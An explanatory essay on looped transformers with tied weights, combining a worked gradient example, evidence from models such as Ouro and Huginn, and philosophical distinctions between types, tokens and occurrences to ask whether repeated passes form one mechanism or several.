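# Whether a looped transformer with tied weights runs one mechanism repeatedly

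## Looped transformers and the question of one mechanism or many

The transformer is the neural network design behind most current language models. An ordinary transformer passes data through a series of layers, each with its own weights. A looped transformer gets some or all of its depth by passing data through the same group of layers several times, with the same weights on every pass.

The natural description of a looped transformer is one mechanism running repeatedly on its own output. But unrolling the loop gives a stack of identical layers, which can be described as several mechanisms of one kind, each running once and passing its result to the next. The two descriptions differ roughly as switching on one light bulb twice differs from switching on two bulbs of the same model. What to count is much less obvious for a computation than for bulbs. Whether there is one mechanism or several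 depends partly on what counts as a mechanism and partly on what trained networks do on each pass.

### What a layer does

A language model splits its input into text tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each one into a vector, a list of numbers. Together, these vectors form the hidden state. Every layer takes the hidden state and outputs a revised version.

The revision happens in two stages. Attention moves information between text tokens. For each text token the layer computes a query vector, a key vector and a value vector. It compares the query of one text token with the keys of the text tokens it may draw on, converts the matches into proportions that add up to one, and mixes the values in those proportions. The vector for "it" can pick up information this way from the vector for a noun earlier in the sentence. Then a small network called the MLP (multilayer perceptron)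 transforms each text token's vector on its own. In the original transformer, which *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) introduced, the MLP computes

FFN(x) = max(0, xW₁ + b₁)W₂ + b₂

Here x is the vector for one token. The matrix W₁ expands it from 512 numbers to 2,048, the max operation replaces negative numbers with zero, and W₂ reduces the result to 512 numbers. Attention and the MLP each add their output to their input, so a layer updates the hidden state rather than replacing it.

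The matrices W₁ and W₂ and the offsets b₁ and b₂ are weights, numbers that training adjusts. The two matrices alone hold about 2.1 million of them, and attention has its own matrices for the queries, keys and values. When the model is in use, the weights stay fixed while the hidden state changes with every input and every layer.

An ordinary transformer already shares some weights. Within a layer, the MLP applies the same weights to every token, but *Attention Is All You Need* gives each layer different ones. In a text of a thousand tokens, a layer therefore applies the same MLP weights at a thousand positions, and people rarely ask whether that makes one MLP or a thousand. A looped transformer also shares weights across depth, where each use of the weights feeds the next.

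### Looped, untied and copied-layer networks

Call the layer or group of layers that repeats the block, and one application of the whole block a pass. If F stands for what the block does to a hidden state, and h(t) is the hidden state after t passes, a loop follows the rule

h(t+1) = F(h(t))

F has no index because it is the same function, with the same weights, for every t. In their survey *Looped Transformers*, Le, Doan and colleagues (2026) add two optional parts to this rule, one that prepares the first hidden state and one that turns the last into a prediction. Running a block of L layers R times gives R × L layer applications with only L layers' worth of weights.

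Written out for four passes, a looped network and an ordinary one look like this:

- looped: h(4) = F(F(F(F(h(0)))))
- untied: h(4) = F₄(F₃(F₂(F₁(h(0)))))

The looped network has tied weights, meaning that it uses the same set of parameters at several points in the computation. In the untied network, each layer has its own parameters, which training may make different, and ordinary transformers do develop layers with quite distinct functions at different depths.

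A copied-layer network is an intermediate case. It has the same formula as the untied network, with four separate blocks, but the weights in F₁, F₂, F₃ and F₄ are equal. It therefore produces the same hidden states and outputs as the loop for every input. *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (2026) gives the general case, in which unrolling a loop of p layers that runs L times produces a transformer of pL layers that repeats the same p layers. Anyone who counts one mechanism in the loop and four in the copied-layer network must base the distinction on something other than hidden states and outputs, perhaps on how the parameters are stored or why they are equal.

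Looped designs differ in how strictly they share weights. Le and colleagues distinguish strict sharing, where all the block's weights are the same on every pass, from relaxed sharing, where each pass adds its own small correction to the common weights. The order of the layers also matters. Two layers A and B can run as A, B, A, B, which is one two-layer block making two passes, or as A, A, B, B, which is two one-layer blocks making two passes each. Both orders use each layer twice, but they can transform the hidden state differently.

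The design goes back to the Universal Transformer. In *Universal Transformers* (2018), Dehghani, Gouws and colleagues argued that the standard transformer, with its fixed stack of distinct layers, had given up older recurrent networks' useful tendency to learn procedures that repeat a step. Recurrent networks usually move along a text and apply the same weights at each new word. The Universal Transformer instead applies the same weights repeatedly to the whole text. In each step, attention exchanges information between positions, and then a transition function with shared weights transforms each position. Before each step, the model also adds to the hidden state a fixed pattern of numbers that encodes which step it is, so the input indicates the current step even though the weights stay the same.

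*Loop the Loopies!* (2026) traces looped transformers back to the Neural GPU of 2016, which repeated a shared transition to learn algorithms. ALBERT, a 2020 language model, shared parameters across its layers mainly to reduce their number. Designers may thus tie weights either to repeat a procedure or to make a network compact, which is one reason the architecture alone does not settle how to describe it.

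### Ouro and Huginn

Two openly released models supply much of the evidence on what trained loops do. They differ in ways that matter for the question.

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, trained Ouro on 7.7 trillion text tokens. The larger version, Ouro-2.6B, has 2.6 billion parameters in a stack of 48 layers. The entire stack is the block, and it runs four times, so a text token goes through 192 layer applications before the model makes a prediction. Training scores the prediction of the next text token after every pass, not just the last, so the output layer has to be able to turn the hidden state at each of those four points directly into a prediction.

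Zhu and colleagues began training Ouro with 24 layers and eight passes, found the training unstable, and cut the passes to four. To make the 2.6B version, they then duplicated the 24 layers to get 48 and continued training. Each layer and its copy started out identical but had separate parameters, so training could change one without changing the other. This is impossible for two passes through a single layer, because they share the same parameters.

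Huginn, which Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, is structured differently. It has 3.5 billion parameters but only eight distinct layers, and was trained on 800 billion text tokens. The first two layers, the prelude, run once and encode the input. The next four, the core, repeat. The last two, the coda, run once and produce the prediction. Geiping and colleagues drew the number of passes through the core at random for each training step, with an average of about 32, and anyone running the finished model can choose the number. At 32 passes, the eight layers give 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layer applications. Training scores only the prediction after the last pass.

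The core also receives more than its own previous result. Its rule is

s(i) = R(e, s(i−1))

where R is the core, s is the hidden state and e is the prelude's encoding of the input. The starting state s(0) is random noise. On every pass a matrix combines e with the current hidden state before the four layers act, a practice known as input injection. Geiping and colleagues justify it by comparison with gradient descent, the procedure that improves a solution by small repeated corrections. Each correction has to consult the data, and a procedure that saw the data only at the start would end up somewhere that depended on where it began. Ouro has no input injection, as Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, note in comparing the two. It fits the plain rule h(t+1) = F(h(t)), and after the first pass the text reaches the block only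 through what earlier passes have made of it.

Unlike the Universal Transformer, Huginn's core does not receive the number of the current pass as an input. Geiping and colleagues tried a version that did, and found that such models could not generalize to more passes than they had trained on. In the released model, the weights and the injected input are the same on every pass, so only the hidden state can make one pass differ from another.

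### Looped models in late 2026

Looping has moved from research models into commercial ones. In November 2026, two companies announced looped models within a few days of each other. Willison (2026) quotes both announcements in *GLM-5.4*. Thinking Machines Lab says its Inkling 2 Mini runs its middle layers three times for every text token. Z.ai says a group of weight-sharing layers in GLM-5.4 runs for several iterations, "refining the hidden states from the previous pass", and that this yields "a deeper network without increasing the parameter count".

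GLM-5.4, at 750 billion parameters, is by far the largest looped model whose size is public. *GLM-5.4 Runs Its Middle Layers Twice* (Maier, 2026) reports that Z.ai converted an ordinary trained model into a looped one by training it further. The first 26 layers run once, layers 27 to 54 run twice, and the last 24 run once, which makes 106 layer applications from 78 layers. The conversion added a gate that controls, for each token and each pass, how much of the block's update enters the hidden state. The second pass also reuses some of the keys and values computed in the first. The two passes therefore share layer weights but do not perform exactly the same operation, so the plain rule describes GLM-5.4 only approximately.

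Smaller open models stay closer to that rule. Sebastian Raschka's *looped depth sharing* lists Nanbeige 4.2 3B, which sends its hidden state through one 22-layer stack twice, alongside Ouro and Dory1.0 4B. *Looping Beyond Twice* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier work on looped mixture-of-experts models, which send each text token through a few MLPs selected from many, typically stopped at two passes because more brought little benefit. Researchers have also added loops to existing models without retraining the layers. Looped-Qwen3, one of the models tested at Apple in *Decoding Looped Transformers Better for (Almost) Free* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), repeats a frozen stretch of middle layers from an ordinary network and damps the updates. *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* (Raschka, 2026) treats talk of the architecture of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra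 as rumour, so it is not evidence of how widely looping is used.

### Two descriptions and one inference

In its short description of GLM-5.4, Z.ai refers both to layers that run for several iterations, which suggests one mechanism working repeatedly, and to "a deeper network", which suggests more layers. Zhu and colleagues describe two similar views of Ouro and call them complementary. In one, a looped model behaves like a deep transformer with all its layers tied, and the benefit is fewer parameters. In the other, the passes are reasoning steps that progressively refine the hidden state.

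In *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, Wang and Reid (2026) compare the looped models Ouro-2.6B and Huginn with an ordinary transformer of 64 untied layers. They describe a looped transformer as either "a deeper transformer that happens to reuse weights" or "one programme run repeatedly", and treat the choice between these descriptions as partly empirical. If only a layer's position in the unrolled depth matters, measurements of how the layer affects later states should show no trace of the loop. If the model re-runs one programme, the measurements should repeat from pass to pass once each is taken relative to its own pass. Their measurements supported both descriptions, each in its own frame of reference. These measurements cannot by themselves settle how many mechanisms there are, because a network with Ouro's weights copied into separate layers would produce the same ones.

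The case for a single mechanism is an inference, and it is easier to examine in pieces:

1. Every pass uses the same weights.
2. So one mechanism is at work in all of them.
3. On each pass after the first, that mechanism acts again.
4. What it acts on is its own output.

Under strict sharing, the weights are the same by design. But "the same" can mean either that the weights are equal in value or that there is only one set of them, and in the copied-layer network they are the same only in value.

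Getting from weights to a mechanism takes more. Philosophers of science commonly understand a mechanism as parts and activities organised so that together they are responsible for some phenomenon. Weights are at most some of the parts. One could also grant that every pass has the same organisation and still conclude that the passes are several tokens of one type: several particular instances, each with its own place in the sequence, of one general kind. ("Token" in this philosophical sense has nothing to do with text tokens.)

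A mechanism acts *again* if it does the same thing another time, at some level of description. *Shared Weights, Selected Computations* (2026) argues that shared layers do not always repeat one learned algorithm, based on evidence from small looped models trained to follow paths through graphs. A fixed function can do different things on different inputs, and each pass receives a different hidden state as input until that state stops changing.

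The phrase "its own output" fits Ouro better than Huginn, whose core receives the encoded text again on every pass and whose first hidden state is noise. The word "own" also depends on the earlier claim that there is one mechanism. If the passes are separate mechanisms, the second works on the first's output, as a layer in an ordinary stack works on the output of the layer below, and nothing in the network acts on its own output.

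## What tying makes identical: equal values and shared parameters

Two people can each have £500 in their own account, or they can share a joint account with £500 in it. Either way, both see the same balance. If one of them then withdraws money, the other's balance falls only if the account is joint.

"The same weights" is ambiguous in this way. It can mean separate weights with equal values, as in the blocks of a copied-layer network, which are like the separate accounts. It can also mean a single set of weights, like the joint account, which every pass of a loop with strict sharing uses. "Numerically identical" is ambiguous too, because an engineer may take it to mean having equal numbers, while philosophers use it to mean being one and the same thing.

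A programmer ties two layers by making both refer to one tensor, the array that holds the weights. 1cademy's *Tied Parameters in Sequential Models* points out that such layers are "not merely equal in value", because any change to the weights of one immediately changes the other.

### A loop with one weight

A block with a single adjustable weight is enough to show the difference. Let the block be F(h) = wh + 1 with w = 0.5, and let the hidden state be one number that starts at 4. Three passes give:

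- 0.5 × 4 + 1 = 3
- 0.5 × 3 + 1 = 2.5
- 0.5 × 2.5 + 1 = 2.25

The copied-layer network has three weights, w₁, w₂ and w₃, each equal to 0.5, and it also produces 3, 2.5 and 2.25.

Suppose the final state should have been 3. Let the loss, the measure of error that training is meant to reduce, be half the squared error, ½(2.25 − 3)². Training computes the gradient of the loss, which is how fast the loss changes as a weight changes, and moves the weight a small step in the opposite direction. Here the step size is 0.02.

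In the copied-layer network, each weight has its own gradient. A small increase in w₃ raises the final state by 2.5 times as much, because w₃ multiplies a state of 2.5. A small increase in w₂ raises the state after the second pass by 3 times as much, and the last pass halves that effect to 1.5. A small increase in w₁ raises the state after the first pass by 4 times as much, and the next two passes each halve that effect, reducing it to 1. Multiplying each weight's effect on the final state by the error, −0.75, gives its gradient.

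| Pass | State going in | Effect of the weight on the final state | Gradient share | Copied weight after the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | −0.75 | 0.515 |
| 2 | 3 | 1.5 | −1.125 | 0.5225 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 2.5 | −1.875 | 0.5375 |

The loop has only one weight, and its gradient is the sum of the three shares, −3.75, so the weight used in every pass moves from 0.5 to 0.575. In the other network, the three copies move by different amounts, which makes it an ordinary untied network after a single training step. On the next run, the loop ends at about 2.67 and the other network at about 2.40.

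### Why the shares add up

The sum follows from calculus and is not a design choice. The loop's final state is 4w³ + w² + w + 1. Its derivative, 12w² + 2w + 1, equals 5 when w is 0.5, and 5 × −0.75 is −3.75. A change in w affects all three passes, and for small changes their effects on the final state add: 1 + 1.5 + 2.5 = 5.

In *Parameter Management*, a discussion thread for a deep learning textbook, a reader asks why the gradients of tied layers add when the chain rule for f(f(x)) multiplies derivatives. That product is the effect of changing the input. In the example it is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, so a small increase in the starting state raises the final state by an eighth as much. Products also occur inside each share, where they carry the effect of an early change through the later passes. *Truncate or Not?* (Xiong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives a general formula of this form, with one term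 for each pass that includes the derivatives of all later passes.

A reply in the PyTorch forum thread *Why weight sharing of input and output embeddings is not broken* describes how software does this. The program adds the gradient from each use to one stored total. The optimizer, which updates the weights, receives only that total and not the number of uses that contributed to it.

Sharing also makes the update more powerful, because every pass applies it. In the example, the final state rises by 0.42 in the loop and by only 0.15 in the copied-layer network, from the same error and the same step size. *DeepLoop* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that if the corrections from R passes all point the same way, the shared update can have up to R times the effect of separate ones, to a first approximation. If they point in unrelated directions, the loop behaves much like an untied network.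 *DeepLoop* allows for the first case by making each layer's contribution weaker relative to the state it updates. In language models the size of GPT-2 small and medium, this lowered the validation loss (the error on text held out from training) at every loop count above one. A looped network can therefore need different treatment in training from an unshared copy, even if the two start with identical outputs.

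In real models, the passes can contribute very unequal shares of the gradient. Shalev Merin (2026), in *How Much Gradient Does Truncated Backprop Lose in Looped Transformers?*, measured these shares in nine looped language models, using a method equivalent to giving each pass its own copy of the weights and reading off each copy's gradient. Many developers save memory by sending corrections back through only the last few passes, which omits the earlier passes' shares. In Ouro-1.4B, omitting the first two of the four passes would drop a part 81% as large as the whole gradient that comes from the final prediction. Ouro's developers do not describe using this shortcut. Huginn's developers used it, sending corrections back through at most the last eight passes. At 32 passes, the missing part is about 36% as large as the whole, measured over part of the block.

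The other 24 passes then contribute nothing to the update, but they use the updated weights next time. If training in the small example used only the last pass, the tied weight would move to 0.5375 for all three passes. In the copied-layer network, w₃ would move to 0.5375, while w₁ and w₂ would stay at 0.5.

### Copies that something keeps equal

A training procedure can also keep separate weights equal. If each of the three copies received the whole sum of −3.75 instead of its own share, all three would move to 0.575 and stay equal as long as training followed that rule. The program would store three weights but train exactly as the loop does.

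Large-scale training can run replicas of a model on different processors, and *Assessing the Scalability of Biologically-Motivated Deep Learning Algorithms and Architectures* (2018) mentions reduced communication between replicas as one benefit of sharing weights. Each replica needs the weights, so one parameter may be stored in many places in memory at once. The copies count as one parameter because the training procedure treats them as one variable and applies every change to all of them.

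*T-REX* describes a looser arrangement. It trains layers with independent parameters, periodically moves those parameters towards their average, and replaces them with the average at the end, so the final model is an exact loop. In the example, averaging the three copies after one step gives 0.525, well below the tied weight's 0.575, because averaging divides the summed correction by three.

The same issue arises in work on vision. A convolutional network applies one small filter, a grid of weights, at every place in an image. Brains have no obvious way to do this, because each connection between neurons has its own strength. In *Towards Biologically Plausible Convolutional Networks*, Pogodin, Lillicrap and colleagues (2021) therefore gave every place separate weights, let them drift apart in training, and interrupted training with a "sleep" phase that made them equal again. On CIFAR-10,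 a standard set of small images, the network without any sharing classified 80.9% of images correctly, and the convolutional network 88.3%. Equalizing the separate weights after every batch of training images raised accuracy to 87.4%, but equalizing them after every hundred batches raised it to only 82.0%.

In *Learning in the Machine*, Ott, Linstead and colleagues (2019) trained networks with separate weights on images shifted to different positions. The weights became approximately equal without any equalizing procedure, because the weights at each position were trained on similar data. Different training data could have made them unequal, so near-equal values are poor evidence of a shared parameter. A shared parameter does guarantee equal values, but only because the same single parameter is used at every position.

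### One filter at every place

If sharing a parameter were enough to make one mechanism, it would do so across places in an image as well as across passes through a loop. Dive into Deep Learning's *From Fully Connected Layers to Convolutions* explains convolution with the children's game "Where's Waldo". Waldo looks the same wherever he stands, so one can sweep a single Waldo detector across the whole image. For a large image, using one rule everywhere and confining it to small neighbourhoods cuts the number of weights from 10¹² to a few hundred. Although it is natural to call this a single detector, a computer can score many places at once without sweeping, so a grid of detectors with common weights is an equally good description.

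The MLP in a transformer layer raises the same question, since it applies the same weights at every text token and its gradient is also a sum over tokens. When Ouro trains on a thousand text tokens, a single MLP weight receives gradient contributions from a thousand positions on each of four passes, 4,000 in all, and the optimizer treats them alike. None of these works draws a conclusion from this about the number of mechanisms. But anyone who infers one mechanism from a loop's summed gradient must also infer one across the text tokens of an ordinary transformer.

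A defender of "same weights, one mechanism" can accept this and hold that a layer has one MLP, used in a thousand places. This is consistent and fits the way engineers talk, but it makes the claim weaker than it seemed. Within a layer, the MLP at one text token does not take the MLP's output at another token as input, so having one mechanism in this sense does not imply that it acts on its own output. That part of the description of a loop has to come from the order in which the uses depend on one another, and the copied-layer network has the same order.

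Language models process the tokens of a prompt together and those of their own reply one by one. The calculation at each position is the same either way, apart from rounding, so it would be odd if a layer had a thousand MLPs while the model processed a prompt and one while it generated a reply. This counts against a distinction the defender might draw between passes and text tokens, on the grounds that passes follow one another while text tokens go through the layer together, and a single thing can work many times but not in many places at once.

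Some interpretability research gives the defender better support. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) defines a network's mechanisms as vectors in parameter space, which has one dimension for every weight. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) argues that if training stores mechanisms in the weights, the weights are a natural place to look for them. On this definition, the small loop has a one-dimensional parameter space and the copied-layer network has a three-dimensional one, and extra passes or text tokens add no dimensions. But these methods try to divide a network's parameters into components, of which any one input needs only a few. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) treats sets of parameters that many inputs use together as candidates for a single mechanism. One block could contain many such mechanisms, and successive passes could use different ones.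 The definition therefore supports the claim that all passes draw on the same set of mechanisms much more strongly than the claim that they all run the same one.

A common design in language models is more direct evidence against the defender's view. Many models use one matrix both to turn text tokens into vectors at the input and to turn the last hidden state into scores for the next token. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, 2026) compared such a matrix in OLMo-1B with the separate input and output matrices of a similar untied model. After a linear alignment, the shared matrix had a similarity of 0.719 to the output matrix and 0.525 to the input matrix. This bias towards the output arose because the gradients from both uses are summed, and the output's share was much larger early in training. When Lopardo and colleagues scaled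 up the input's share, the bias shrank. Looking up a token and predicting one are different jobs, and few people would call them one mechanism even though they share a matrix.

The defender can fairly answer that the matrix has different surroundings at the two ends, whereas every pass of a strict loop has the same layers in the same arrangement. This reply concedes that sharing parameters is not enough without the arrangement. In *Tying the Loop* (2026), for example, consecutive layers share the weights of their expert MLPs but keep their own attention, normalization and routers (which choose the experts), so the same MLPs run inside several different layers. Requiring the same weights in the same arrangement avoids these counterexamples. But if "the same weights" means equal values, the copied-layer network also meets this condition, so the defender needs the single set of parameters to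 matter in its own right.

### The weight as number, record and working part

Part of the difficulty is that "weight" can mean several things. It can mean the number 0.5, which is the same number in both small networks and in any unrelated program that uses it. It can mean an entry in memory that a program reads and can overwrite. Or it can mean a working part, whatever multiplies the hidden state by 0.5 on a particular pass.

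Tying guarantees the same weight values on every pass by having the passes read one stored copy, or several copies that the system keeps synchronized. It is less clear whether the passes also share one working part, because memory only stores the values. Arithmetic circuits do the multiplication, and they may be different circuits each time. The same is true when the program reads a value from three separate copies.

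Researchers who agree that there is only one set of weights still differ over whether there is one block or several. Li and colleagues describe one physical block that the computation visits once per round. *Recursive transformers for semiconductor thermo-mechanical reliability* (2026) describes "multiple replicas" of a transformer that all share a single set of weights.

After training, the weights normally stay fixed, so the copies in a copied-layer network can remain equal indefinitely. The network still differs from the loop in what would happen if someone changed a weight. Overwriting the loop's 0.5 with 0.6 changes all three passes, and the final state becomes 2.824. Overwriting only w₂ in the copied-layer network gives 2.4. A person who counts mechanisms by what can change separately therefore has a reason to find one in the loop and three in the copied-layer network, even when the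 two produce identical numbers. But software can also substitute 0.6 on only the loop's second pass, without changing the stored 0.5, and the final state is then also 2.4.

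## Types, tokens and occurrences applied to the passes

When software substitutes 0.6 for 0.5 on the second pass only, it changes what the block does at that point in the sequence but does not change the stored block. Describing this requires one word for the block and another for its appearance at a particular point. Philosophers have drawn such distinctions for words, numbers, songs and events. None of their examples is a looped transformer, so applying the distinctions to its passes goes beyond what they wrote.

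### Types and tokens

The philosopher C. S. Peirce introduced the terms "type" and "token" in 1906 with a problem about counting words. *Types and Tokens* (Liebesman, 2026) quotes most of the passage. A printed page has about twenty *thes*, and someone estimating the length of a book counts them as twenty words. Yet English has only one word "the". Peirce called the one word a type and each of the twenty inscriptions a token.

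He defines a token as either a single event, which happens once, or a single object, which is in one place at any one moment. In a looped transformer, each pass is such an event, and the stored block is, at least roughly, such an object. One run of the copied-layer network with three layers involves three tokens of each kind. One run of a three-pass loop involves three event tokens but only one object token, so "three tokens of one type" describes the loop's passes but not its stored block.

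The phrase also conveys little until someone names the type. Liebesman points out that English allows "type of" before any noun, and taking such talk at face value yields an enormous number of types. The layers of an untied network are all tokens of the type "transformer layer", whatever their weights. A narrower type is "application of F", where F is a particular function from hidden states to hidden states. In the small example from the previous section, F halves a number and adds one. Every pass of the loop and every pass of the copied-layer network belongs to this type. The layers of a trained untied network generally compute different functions, so they do not all belong to this type.

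Tokens of one type can differ a good deal. "Color" and "colour" are the same word, and so is a child's misspelling with a "k". Linda Wetzel, who wrote the earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Types and Tokens*, concluded that the tokens of a word often have nothing interesting in common except being tokens of that word. The passes of a loop have more in common, since they all apply F. They are all applications of F even if one pass changes the hidden state a great deal and a later one hardly changes it. Evidence that passes have different effects can show only that they belong to different narrower types, such as "application of F that carries information from a noun to a pronoun".

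### One thing in several places

Wetzel's entry adds occurrences, a category that discussions of types and tokens often leave out. Her example is Gertrude Stein's line "Rose is a rose is a rose is a rose." A printed copy of the line contains ten word tokens of three word types. The line itself is the abstract sequence of words that every copy reproduces, so it contains no tokens. It contains only three word types but is ten words long. Logicians say that it contains ten *occurrences* of words.

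In the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, the number 1 occurs twice, although there is only one number 1. Concrete things can also occur more than once in a sequence. Wetzel mentions a person who appears twice in the sequence of New Jersey's million-dollar lottery winners.

How can one thing be there twice without there being two of it? Peter Simons concluded in 1982 that it cannot, and that two occurrences require two tokens. Wetzel replied in 1993 that an occurrence involves a thing, a sequence and the thing's position in that sequence. One way to spell this out is to write 0, 1, 0, 1 as a list of pairs:

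(1st, 0), (2nd, 1), (3rd, 0), (4th, 1)

The pairs (2nd, 1) and (4th, 1) are different, but they contain the same number, so the answer doesn't require a second number 1. It also doesn't require a new kind of entity, because occurrences are built from things and positions.

In the loop, the hidden state goes through one stored block, B, three times, so the sequence of blocks is B, B, B. In the copied-layer network, the sequence is B₁, B₂, B₃. The copies compute the same function F as B, so listing functions instead of stored blocks gives F, F, F for both networks. One function therefore occurs three times in each network, but only the loop has one stored block occurring three times.

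Simons's principle looks less plausible for the loop than it may for words on a page. If three occurrences of B required three tokens of B, the loop would have to store three blocks, but it stores one. The lottery suggests he may have been right that each occurrence requires something distinct. The list contains one person but two wins, and each win is a separate event. Likewise, the loop has one stored block but three separate applications of it. The copied-layer network is more like a list in which identical triplets have each won once.

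On Wetzel's definition, the number of occurrences also depends on the structure in which they are counted. F occurs once in the program "repeat three times: replace h with F(h)" and three times in the formula F(F(F(h))), though both describe the same loop. Huginn's core has no definite number of occurrences until someone chooses how many passes to run. GLM-5.4's written-out sequence has 106 layer occurrences but only 78 layers.

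A type can occur several times in a structure without the occurrences being in any order. Methane contains hydrogen four times, for example, with no first or last occurrence. David Lewis used such cases to argue against structural universals, which are types built out of simpler types. There is only one type hydrogen, and it is hard to see how a structure could contain it four times. Wetzel replied much as she had for sequences. An MLP's uses at different text tokens resemble hydrogen in methane because none feeds another, whereas each pass of a loop feeds the next.

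In 2026, Liebesman's entry replaced Wetzel's in the encyclopedia. His has no section on occurrences and discusses neither Simons's denial nor Wetzel's reply, though it offers no argument against them. It concentrates on words, mental states and artworks that can have many instances, such as songs. Liebesman also suggests that "type" and "token" may cover a family of different distinctions. That could well be true of looped transformers. A function and a design for a block are both general, but the function's applications are particular events, while the blocks built from the design are particular objects.

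### What holds of the block only at one position

A thing can have properties in one position that it lacks in another. In *Terms in Bondage*, the philosopher of language Nathan Salmon (2006) distinguishes what is true of an expression itself from what is true of it as it occurs within a longer expression. *A Theory of Bondage* gives an example in which the variable x stands for the actor Brando. In a formula that begins "for some x", a later occurrence of the same variable does not stand for Brando, because the opening phrase binds it.

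The weight in the small loop is 0.5 at every position, but it multiplies a state of 3 only at the second. A small change in the weight also affects the final state by a different amount through each position. Each share of the gradient therefore belongs to one occurrence of the weight, and the sum of the shares belongs to the weight itself. Likewise, overwriting the stored value replaces the weight, while substituting a value on one pass replaces only one occurrence.

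So if the second pass of a trained model is found to do something different from the third, the finding describes one block at two positions. It does not show that there are two blocks, just as a lottery win in winter and another in summer do not show that there were two winners. The finding would still matter to anyone who identifies mechanisms by what they do on a given pass.

### Whether an event can happen again

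The examples so far have been words, numbers and blocks, but people also say that events recur. The sun rises every morning, and the same thing seems to happen each time. In 1970 Roderick Chisholm took this literally and held that one event can recur. Donald Davidson replied that events are particulars, so each sunrise is a new event.

Davidson's view is attractive partly because it explains why "Brutus stabbed Caesar with a knife" implies "Brutus stabbed Caesar". On this view, the first sentence reports a particular stabbing and adds that Brutus did it with a knife, so leaving out the addition still leaves a report of the stabbing. Likewise, if the second pass turned 3 into 2.5 in a thousandth of a second, then it turned 3 into 2.5.

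Chisholm's events are closer to facts, which makes them very fine-grained. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Events* (2002) explains, that Caesar died is one event on this view, and that he died violently is another. Davidson would count one death with two descriptions. On Chisholm's view, the event of the block's being applied happens three times in a three-pass run, but the event of its turning 4 into 3 happens only once. If the hidden state reached 2, which the block in the example returns unchanged, the same event, the block's turning 2 into 2, would happen on every further pass. For Davidson, each pass is a new event, however closely it resembles the one before.

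On Davidson's view, the loop and the copied-layer network each contain three events, so the count alone does not distinguish them. On Chisholm's view, "F's being applied" recurs in both networks, but "B's being applied" recurs only in the loop, because the copied-layer network runs three different blocks once each. As before, the result depends on whether the description refers to a function or a stored block.

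An example in Jonathan Bennett's *What Events Are* fits the two networks closely. When a sparrow falls, any falling thing can share the property of falling, but the fall itself is a particular event. Another fall occurs when another sparrow falls or when the same sparrow falls again. Each pass is likewise a new event in both networks, but the copied-layer network uses a different copy of the layer each time, as when another sparrow falls, while the loop reuses the same layer, as when the same sparrow falls again.

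If an event is an object's having a property at a time, two passes of the loop are two events because they happen at different times, even though they involve the same object and the same property. Two passes of the copied-layer network happen at different times and also involve different objects. The claim that a mechanism "acts again" therefore requires only that one thing act on several occasions. Each action can be a new event, as Davidson holds, so the claim does not depend on Chisholm's view that the same event can recur.

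Other philosophers treat processes as lasting things, so that when someone walks down a street, the whole process of walking is going on at every moment. On this view, one process could be under way throughout all three passes. But the same would be true of the copied-layer network, and perhaps of an ordinary untied one, so being a single process in this sense does not depend on tied weights.

### Kaplan's lasting words

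David Kaplan proposed a different model for words in 1990. He took types to be eternal and unchanging, whereas people create words, and words change. For example, "doubt" was once spelled "dout". *Types and Tokens*, Miller's entry in another encyclopedia, summarizes Kaplan's model. On this model, an utterance or inscription is a *stage* of a word, and the word is a lasting thing that consists of its stages, much as a person's life might consist of childhood and later periods.

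The stages belong to the same word because people pass the word on by repeating it, not because the stages resemble each other. Kaplan imagined someone who faithfully repeats each word she hears, while filters distort the sounds she produces. He thought she would still be saying the words she heard, however different the results sounded.

If passes are stages, the loop's block is one lasting thing with three stages in each run and many more over its lifetime. This model accounts well for training. A training step changes the block's weights and therefore the function it computes, but when engineers speak of training a block, they mean that it is the same block before and after. A function cannot change in this way, so a block that persists through training must be something other than a function. On Kaplan's account, words similarly persist through changes of spelling.

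The copied-layer network fits Kaplan's model less easily, because the number of lasting things depends on the network's history. If someone made all three blocks by copying one original, the blocks descend from it much as later uses of a word descend from earlier ones, and their passes could be treated as stages of one lasting thing. If the three blocks arrived at the same weights independently, they would be three lasting things. By descent, each of Ouro's duplicated layers and its copy would be like one word with two spellings, though few engineers would count them that way. Kaplan's model explains how a block can last through changes, but it counts by ancestry, so it can group together blocks that a program stores and trains separately.

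The choice between this model and types is also less sharp than it first seemed. John Hawthorne and Ernest Lepore replied in 2011 that one can treat words as types without making types eternal or defining them by spelling. They compared words with species, which can be abstract even if an animal's shape isn't what makes it a member. Liebesman reports that Kaplan mostly conceded, calling the type–token terminology too useful to attack. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Types and Tokens*, his one reservation was about Peirce's calling tokens "replicas", which suggests that they resemble their type. Kaplan thought that the intention to produce a word was enough. Liebesman adds that if types come with no commitments, it is hard to see what the concept explains. It is similarly hard to see what calling every pass a token of one type explains without an account of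 what makes a pass a token of that type.

Ben Caplan and Carl Matheson hold a related view of music, that a musical work is the sum of its performances and each new performance adds a part to it. If a looped mechanism were likewise the sum of its passes, the second pass would add another part to the mechanism, and it would be wrong to say that the mechanism had acted *again*. The claim that one mechanism acts repeatedly therefore requires a block that is wholly present on every pass.

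### Counting the passes

Rood (2005), in *Type-Occurrence-Token*, quotes the logician John Corcoran on the word "letter". The word contains four different letters and six letter occurrences, and writing it once creates six new letter tokens. Corcoran notes that the number of letter occurrences in a word always equals the number of letter tokens in one inscription of it.

This rule holds for the marks on the paper but not for the equipment that makes them. A typewriter has one piece of metal for lower-case "t" and strikes the paper with it twice to type "letter". A printer who sets the word by hand needs two pieces with a "t" on them. The typewriter uses four pieces of metal for the word and the printer uses six, although the word on the paper is the same. In this respect the loop resembles the typewriter, and the copied-layer network resembles the hand-set line. The comparison goes no further,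 because the second strike of the "t", unlike the loop's second pass, does not work on the result of the first.

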